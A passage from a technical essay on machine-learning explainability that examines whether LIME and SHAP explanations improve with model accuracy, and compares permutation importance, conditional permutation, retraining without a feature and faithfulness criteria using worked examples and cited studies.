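SHAP could have described all of these models correctly and still produced Thackshanaramana's result. Two models can agree on the label for every case but compute different probabilities, and SHAP usually explains the probabilities or similar scores. Logistic regression can't represent an interaction without an extra term for it, so it approximates the interaction through the separate effects of the features. A faithful explanation of that model should therefore differ from one of a tree-based model that has learned the interaction.

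When Wang and colleagues averaged explanations over the ten models for each dataset, LIME's strength alignment improved. The effect on SHAP's direction alignment is unclear, because they report an improvement in the main text and a decline in the appendix. An average over ten models does not describe any one of them, so it is of little use to someone who needs to know how one model reached a decision.

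### Repeatable explanations

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, tested whether explanation quality rises with accuracy, using 25 real datasets for which the true ranking of the features is unknown. They lowered accuracy by training random forests, XGBoost and two simpler kinds of model on smaller and smaller parts of the training data. At each size, they drew 200 random samples, trained a new model on each and recorded how it ranked the features.

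They scored the rankings in two ways. One score is the share of the 200 runs that returned the most common top three. No other top three can occur more often, so this share is an upper limit on how often a run returned the true one. The other score is based on how many pairs of features two runs put in opposite orders, with more weight on the highest ranks. For example, the orders A, B, C and B, A, C differ in one pair out of three, so their unweighted distance is 1/3.

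Both scores rose with accuracy. SHAP always did better than LIME on individual predictions, for both random forests and XGBoost. Logistic regression coefficients gave the best global rankings when accuracy was high.

These results show that explanations become more repeatable, but not that they become more correct. The alphabetical method would again get a perfect repeatability score. A larger training set makes a model more accurate and less dependent on which examples are in the sample, so accuracy and repeatability would both rise even if the explanation method had a constant bias.

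Low repeatability doesn't prove that an explanation is bad either, since the new models may rely on different copies of a feature. Liu and Udell want to help data scientists draw conclusions about the world, and for that purpose such instability is a useful warning. It is much weaker evidence about whether LIME or SHAP described each of the 200 models correctly.

### Explanations of better networks

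The best-known evidence that explanations may get worse as accuracy rises comes from image recognition. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 30,000 small neural networks that differed only in training settings, such as the optimizer or weight initialization. Its four explanation methods, including the gradient and Integrated Gradients, mark the pixels that supposedly mattered for a prediction. The study did not test LIME or random forests.

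For each image, the researchers measured how much a change in training settings altered the prediction and how much it altered the explanation. If explanations reflect predictions, the two effects should be correlated. Their ideal was an artificial "explanation" that repeats the prediction, which gives a correlation of 1.

For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation generally rose with accuracy but remained moderate even in the better networks. The researchers then shuffled the predictions and recalculated the explanations to estimate how much of the settings' influence on the explanation passed through the prediction. By this measure, the gap between the real methods and the ideal widened as accuracy rose. For the other two methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence bypassed the prediction.

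Karimi and colleagues find this concerning because accurate networks are the ones people are likely to use. Their result is a fair warning to anyone who treats an explanation as a summary of the prediction, but it is weak evidence that explanations of accurate networks are unfaithful. Their standard would penalize an explanation for changing when the prediction doesn't, yet a faithful explanation can change in this way, as with the mushroom forests that use odor and spore color.

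Accuracy also makes this problem worse. Accurate networks mostly give the same, correct prediction, so their predictions vary too little for explanations to vary much with them. The networks may still use different pixels, and faithful explanations would show this. Testing whether these differences account for the widening gap would require altering the pixels and measuring how each network responds.

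### Near-perfect AUC in Madagascar

In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) report explanations that seem to have failed for models with almost perfect scores. They predicted the severity of chronic malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar from 83 features, such as rainfall, rice production and market prices. On test data, a random forest and a neural network each had an AUC of 0.999, and XGBoost had 0.992. But for some of XGBoost's predictions, TreeSHAP gave every feature an importance of exactly zero.

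These zeros seem more likely to come from a numerical problem, or a mix-up about which class the program was explaining, than to be a real finding. The researchers conclude that no feature mattered because the model was already certain, but this can't be right if TreeSHAP was working properly. Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. About 45% of the records belong to the most common class, so if the model is certain that a record belongs to it, the values should add up to roughly 0.55 on the probability scale and can't all be zero. Whatever the cause, the high AUC did not reveal the failure.

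Their other main result concerns fidelity, which they measure by replacing the features an explanation ranks highest with their average values. If $f(x)$ is the original output and $f(x_{\setminus k})$ is the output after replacing the top $k$ features, fidelity is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$F_k = 1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

For XGBoost, SHAP's fidelity was 0.620 whether the researchers replaced 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 of the 83 features, and LIME's was nearly identical. The researchers attribute this to the model's overconfidence and conclude that fidelity could no longer distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

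The formula suggests a more favorable interpretation. The text of the paper describes a fidelity near 1 as a sign that the top features matter, but by the formula it means that replacing them hardly changed the output. Converting some of the results into changes in the output makes this easier to see:

| Model and method | Average change after replacing the top 3 features | Average change after replacing the top 82 |
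|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 38% | 38% |
| Random forest, SHAP | 14% | 24% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 16% | 27% |
| Neural network, LIME | 2% | 27% |

For XGBoost, replacing three features had as much effect on average as replacing nearly all of them. We would see this if the model relied on three features or fewer and both methods had found them, so the flat curve may be a sign of good explanations. It isn't proof, because replacing features with averages can create unrealistic records, and different changes can have the same average size.

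The reversed scale also affects the "Trust Score", which combines fidelity with stability. For the neural network, SHAP's top three features had eight to ten times as much effect as LIME's, but LIME got the higher Trust Score, 0.812 to 0.729. When Ralinirina and colleagues simplified the neural network, its AUC fell to 0.888 and its Trust Scores rose. The higher scores aren't evidence that less accurate models have better explanations, because the score rises when a method names features that don't matter.

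The dataset is also very small. It has 253 records (208 for training and 45 for testing), and the rarest of the four classes has only three. The records come from 23 regions over more than a decade, so with a random split, the training data will usually include other years from the same region as a test record. The models may have scored so well partly by recognizing regions.

Overfitting, which the researchers suspect, probably did not flatten the curve. A simpler version of XGBoost had an even higher test AUC of 0.997, and its curve was almost as flat, with fidelity falling only from 0.715 to 0.712. The study is useful mainly as an example of how an explanation can fail, or a measure of explanations can mislead, without any sign of trouble in the AUC.

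### What accuracy tracks

Most of the positive evidence compares explanations with the rule behind the data. The difference between them has two possible sources, which we can separate with the distance between rankings that counts pairs in opposite orders. Let $E$ be the explanation's ranking of the features, $M$ the ranking by how much the model actually depends on them, and $R$ the ranking by their role in the rule. Then

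$$d(E,R)\le d(E,M)+d(M,R)$$

As a model learns more of the rule, $d(M,R)$ tends to shrink, but $d(E,M)$, which measures how unfaithful the explanation is to the model, need not change. Higher accuracy therefore tends to make explanations truer to the data mainly when they are already faithful to the model. This fits the grammar experiment, where SHAP's score rose as the forest improved and LIME's did not. If most of LIME's error came from LIME itself, a better forest could do little to reduce it.

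*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) studied models that answer questions about computer-generated images, using data that recorded which objects mattered for each question. Across models, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.14 with how well explanations matched this record. For individual answers, the connection again depended on whether the explanation was faithful. A separate test measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the highlighted parts of the image and recording the change in the model's confidence. When explanations were faithful, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the worst matches to about 90% for the best. When explanations were unfaithful, the match had almost no connection with whether the answer was correct.

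Less evidence exists on whether faithfulness itself rises with accuracy, and that evidence does not suggest a close connection. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time on 32 real datasets. The study compared cases that all of its models classified correctly with cases that all of them got wrong. It measured faithfulness by changing features and checking how the predictions responded, and it also measured the explanations' stability and complexity. Explanation quality did not consistently follow predictive performance and seemed to depend more on the data's complexity and how the features were distributed.

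*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) argues that alignment between explanation and model cannot arise from predictive performance. The argument depends on a strict definition of alignment, under which a model must calculate its prediction from the attributions themselves. A LIME explanation of an ordinary random forest would not qualify, however well it described the forest. But the point also applies to faithfulness in the looser sense, because training a model to predict labels does nothing to make LIME's samples or its linear surrogate suit that model.

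Even where accuracy and explanation quality are correlated, exceptions are common. If both quantities are normally distributed, the figures from the grammar experiment imply that when the forest's AUC on a dataset is one standard deviation above average, SHAP's explanations still have about a 21% chance of being worse than average, and LIME's have about a 30% chance. Someone with a single forest can't tell from its AUC whether it is one of these exceptions.

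A change can make a model more accurate but its explanation less true to the data. In the earlier example, where the label is the sign of $x_1+x_2$, adding the sum as a third feature makes the forest almost perfectly accurate, but an explanation faithful to the model then ranks the sum above $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two features in the rule.

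## Checking which features a model uses

Neither high accuracy nor a convincing explanation shows which features a forest uses, so anyone who needs to know has to test the forest itself. The available tests measure different things, and when features are redundant they can give very different results for the same forest. The forest trained on eight copies of one feature is an example:

| Test | What it measures | Result for the eight-copies forest | Cost |
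|---|---|---|---|
| Change $x_1$ in one input | Whether this prediction responds to $x_1$ alone | The probability moves by 0.125, but the label stays the same | One extra prediction |
| Permute $x_1$ | Whether the forest's accuracy depends on $x_1$ alone | Accuracy stays at 100% | One pass over the data |
| Permute all eight copies together | Whether its accuracy depends on the group | Accuracy falls to 50% | One pass over the data |
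| Permute $x_1$ conditionally | Whether it gains anything from $x_1$ beyond what the other features provide | No prediction changes | A model of $x_1$ given the other features |
| Retrain without $x_1$ | Whether the data need $x_1$ | Accuracy stays at 100% | A new forest |

### Permuting one feature or a group

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001, along with random forests. The test shuffles one feature's values among the examples, leaves the other features alone and records how much the model's loss increases. For $n$ examples, the importance of feature $j$ is

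$$VI_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

where $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is example $i$ with its shuffled value of feature $j$. The test works for any model and requires no retraining.

In the eight-copies forest, shuffling $x_1$ does not lower accuracy, because changing a single copy never changes the predicted label. But it does change the predicted probability, which shows that the forest responds to $x_1$.

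The same thing happens with real data in scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, which trains a random forest to classify breast tumors. The forest is about 97% accurate on test data, but permuting any single feature lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 0.012. Permuting one feature doesn't measure whether the forest can do without the whole group of features correlated with it, so these low scores don't contradict the high accuracy, although the developers describe them as doing so.

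Their remedy is to group correlated features, keep one from each group and train a second forest on the features kept. The second forest is also about 97% accurate and is easier to explain, but its importance scores don't show which features the first forest used.

Permuting related features together is a better way to test the first forest. *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data* (2014) applies the same permutation to every feature in a group, so each example receives all its new values from one other example. If we instead shuffle five of the eight copies separately, the label changes only when all five values change, which happens in one example out of 32, so accuracy stays at about 97%. A shared shuffle changes all five together in half of the examples, and accuracy falls to 50%. It also keeps the correlations within the group.

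Choosing the groups is difficult because thirty features form more than a billion possible groups, so testers have to rely on correlations or their knowledge of the subject. Correlations can miss redundancy. If one feature is the sum of ten independent features with equal variance, the ten determine it completely, but each has a correlation of only 0.32 with it.

Comparing the scores of different groups can also be misleading. In a simulation in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021), the trees in a forest split first on features from one highly correlated group more often than on any others, even when those features had no influence on the outcome. They rarely split first on the influential features of a weakly correlated group. A group's high score may therefore correctly reflect how much the forest uses the group but be a poor guide to how much the group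 influences the outcome in the data.

### Unrealistic inputs

Permuting a feature separately from those it correlates with can create cases unlike any in the training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status would create about as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features all had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In random forests trained on 2,000 examples, permutation importance ranked these two above the other three with a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. In linear models, the ranking matched the weights.

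A second simulation shows how the forest contributes to this. The outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ follows $x_1$ closely but does not itself affect the outcome. Where there are training data, the forest's predictions change almost only with $x_1$. But no training examples combine a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$. For such a point, each tree predicts the average outcome of examples where both features are high or where both are low, depending on its splits. The forest's prediction therefore also changes with $x_2$ there, so $x_2$ gets some importance.

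Hooker and Mentch count this as an error because $x_2$ plays no part in the rule. It describes the forest correctly, but mostly its behavior on inputs that never occur. They also suggest that the correlated features rank so high in the first simulation partly because together they carry a stronger signal, so trees split on them more often. To that extent, the forest does rely on them more.

The damage also depends on the type of model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, trained several models to predict house prices in Boston. For a linear regression with interactions, the importance of a zoning variable fell from about 220 to 0.72 when they allowed only realistic replacement values. For a house with a predicted price of $6,000 under the same regression, SHAP attributed $448,000 to the property tax rate. The calculation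 included altered versions of the house, one with a predicted price of minus $1 million.

The random forest's scores changed much less. A likely reason is that a forest averages outcomes in the training data, so its predictions can't fall outside the range of real prices, though they can still be arbitrary within that range.

### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation avoids most unrealistic inputs by choosing replacement values that fit the example's other features. Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests that shuffles a feature's values only among examples with similar values of the features it correlates with, so pregnancy status would be shuffled only among women. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes another version, which predicts the feature from the others by regression and adds a randomly drawn prediction error.

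But this also changes what the test measures. In the eight-copies data, the only realistic replacement for $x_1$ is the value it already has, so every copy gets a score of zero. A forest that used only $x_1$ would get the same scores.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) shows how this distorts rankings in a linear model. If the features are normally distributed with a variance of 1, a feature's conditional importance is proportional to its squared weight times $1-\rho^2$, the same factor as for near-copies. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, while $x_3$ is independent of them and has a weight of 0.2. The scores are 0.02 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.04 for $x_3$. So $x_3$ ranks first, although changing it moves the output only a fifth as much as changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ by the same amount.

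Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation or retraining over ordinary permutation. Zhu and Apley object that underestimating a feature's importance is just as bad as relying on unrealistic inputs. Their objection seems right if the goal is to find out which features a model uses, because a model can rely entirely on a feature whose conditional score is zero.

Using both tests is better still. If ordinary permutation changes the output a lot and conditional permutation barely does, the model responds to the feature, but the feature adds little to what the other features provide. The conditional test takes more work because it requires modeling each feature given the others, and errors in that model can produce unrealistic inputs again.

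Zhu and Apley propose moving a feature in small steps and adding up the changes in output, while keeping the other features at values that occur in the data. In the linear example, this ranks the features by their weights. It helps less with binary features that are exact copies of each other, because even the smallest step, from 0 to 1, makes the copies differ.

### Retraining without a feature

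The leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) method retrains a model without one feature and compares its prediction errors with the original model's. This avoids unrealistic inputs because both models make predictions only for real examples. However, the new model may use different features from the old one, so the comparison shows whether accurate prediction requires the feature, not whether the original model used it.

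The forest that classifies the artificial mushrooms by spore color alone is 99% accurate. A new forest trained without spore color could learn the odor rule and reach 100%. Spore color would then score minus one percentage point, even though the original forest used no other feature. A large drop in accuracy is more informative because of the accuracy bound, provided the new forest is a good one.

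In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, retraining and conditional permutation ranked the features in the same order. When they predicted hourly bike rentals with a random forest, temperature appeared important under ordinary permutation but not after retraining, probably because the data also include the "feels like" temperature. They recommend removing or permuting pairs of features together before retraining, which can reveal this kind of redundancy.

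Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, score each feature after removing the features that correlate with it among examples of the same class. They train one forest with the feature and one without it, and compare the two forests' accuracy. They tested this on measurements of wheat kernels, where compactness is a function of area and perimeter. Compactness had an ordinary permutation importance of almost zero, but it got a small positive score once the related measurements were removed.

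Such a score helps someone decide which measurements to collect, but it is less useful for checking which features an existing forest uses. An exact copy of a feature would score as high as the original even if the forest never used the copy. Computing the score also requires training two new forests per feature, and more if the tester repeats the training to rule out chance differences.

### Checking LIME's output

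Other tests examine the explanation, and most require only a few more runs of LIME. The first compares the surrogate's output with the forest's, both for the input being explained and for new samples around it. A large difference suggests that the explanation is unreliable, but the surrogate can closely match the forest and still be wrong about less important features.

Suppose a forest's output is 0.9 if $x_1$ is 1, plus 0.1 if exactly one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1. With these three features and LIME's default settings, the surrogate accounts for about 99% of the variation in the output, because most of that variation comes from $x_1$. Yet for the input (1, 1, 0), it gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ coefficients with a magnitude of about 0.015, even though changing either one alone changes the output by 0.1.

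Running LIME with different random seeds shows how much of a ranking is sampling noise. Conti and colleagues average the attributions over all runs, select the top features of the average and count how many individual runs return the same set. If 20 out of 20 fresh runs return a set chosen beforehand, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of all runs would. Conti and colleagues also prove that the weight of evidence for the average explanation tends to infinity as the variation between runs disappears, which holds even if that explanation is wrong.

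A third check is to try several kernel widths. In the example with the top quarters, where LIME wrongly ranked $x_1$ first, halving the default width changes the coefficients from 0.22 and −0.11 to 0.11 and −0.22, which reverses the ranking. Intervening on the forest confirms that the second ranking is correct.

A ranking or sign that stays the same at every width can still be wrong. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.6, LIME's coefficient for the input 0.55 has the wrong sign at every width, because the error comes from the bin.

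For tree-based models, researchers can also compare LIME with interventional TreeSHAP, which fits no surrogate and gives exact Shapley values for a fixed set of reference examples. Checking that these values have the correct sum would also catch all-zero explanations like those in the Madagascar study. The two methods use different scales, so their values can differ even when both are correct. In the eight-copies forest, LIME gives each feature 0.125 and TreeSHAP gives 0.0625.

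Agreement between LIME and TreeSHAP does not prove that a model uses the features they identify, because both methods combine feature values that may never occur together. Comparing equally accurate models is a separate check, but agreement among them is better evidence about the data than about any one forest.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a dry run that tests the explanation method on the user's own data. With tabular data, the user can replace the labels with coin tosses, add a column that correlates with the new labels and train a random forest. If the forest is clearly more than 50% accurate on enough test data, it must be using the new column, and LIME should usually rank that column first.

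The user could also plant two identical columns, change each separately to see how much the forest responds, and compare the results with LIME's coefficients. Each dry run requires training a new forest. LIME may find a single strong column but miss an interaction, so an XOR pair is worth planting too. LIME would probably miss the pair in a table with many columns.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

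Researchers have also proposed scores meant to measure an explanation's faithfulness directly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) showed that such scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

Two of the criteria they examine apply to an explanation that names a set of important features, $R$. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the class it predicts, $x^R$ the input with only the named features kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with the named features removed. Then

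$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The named features should support the prediction by themselves, so sufficiency should be low. The prediction should also weaken without them, so comprehensiveness should be high.

Redundant features can make an explanation score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a forest outputs 1 if at least one of two copies of a feature, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is 1. For an input where both are 1, an explanation names only $x_1$. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. Keeping only $x_1$ leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible value. Removing $x_1$ also leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible value for this forest.

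The paper's own example has four features, all equal to 1, and again sets removed features to 0. On a probability scale, the model's score for the full input is 1. Three explanations each name two features:

| Features named | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
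| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The explanation that names features 2 and 3 scores best on sufficiency, while the one that names 3 and 4 scores best on comprehensiveness. A third criterion, infidelity, here compares each feature's attribution with the effect of removing that feature alone. These effects are 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so an explanation that reports exactly these numbers gets a perfect score. But its top two features are 1 and 2, the pair that scores worst on both of the other criteria. The researchers constructed this model to produce the disagreement, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

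Shanklin and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation has to make a true claim about the model, but that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what that claim is. They don't recommend a single best criterion. Evaluators should therefore decide what people will use the explanation for, choose a criterion that fits this use, and report the choice with their reasons.

They apply this to the notices US lenders must send when refusing credit, which have to state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by their Shapley values, calculated relative to an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use,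 so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either the late payments or the inquiries.

Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking reasons by their individual effects doesn't always work. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so both would appear to have no effect.

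Their advice seems sensible, but a developer could abuse it by picking whichever criterion makes an explanation look best. Developers should choose the criterion before they calculate any scores.

### Using a model that people can read

Most of these checks are necessary because nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Fisher and Borgonovo papers, argues that people should use an interpretable model instead for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about the model somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model. She also argues that interpretable models are often about as accurate as complicated ones when the features are meaningful.

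The real mushroom data support her argument. Duch's rules about odor and green spore prints misclassify only 48 of 8,124 samples, an accuracy of 99.4%, and anyone can see which features they use.

Still, a type of model that is readable for one problem may not be readable for another. If the label is the sign of $x_1+x_2$, a linear model needs only two weights. A single decision tree with an evenly stepped boundary needs 49 splits to reach 99% accuracy, too many for most people to work out the rule from the tree.

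An interpretable model shows exactly which features it uses, but when features are redundant, these can differ from the features that generated the labels. In the eight-copies data, a tree with one split could use $x_5$ and be 100% accurate. Changing $x_5$ would reverse every prediction, while changing $x_1$, which generated the labels, would reverse none. Neither the tree nor more data in which the copies always agree would reveal that $x_1$ generated the labels. Finding out requires knowing how the data arose, or changing one of the copies in the real world and observing whether the true label changes.
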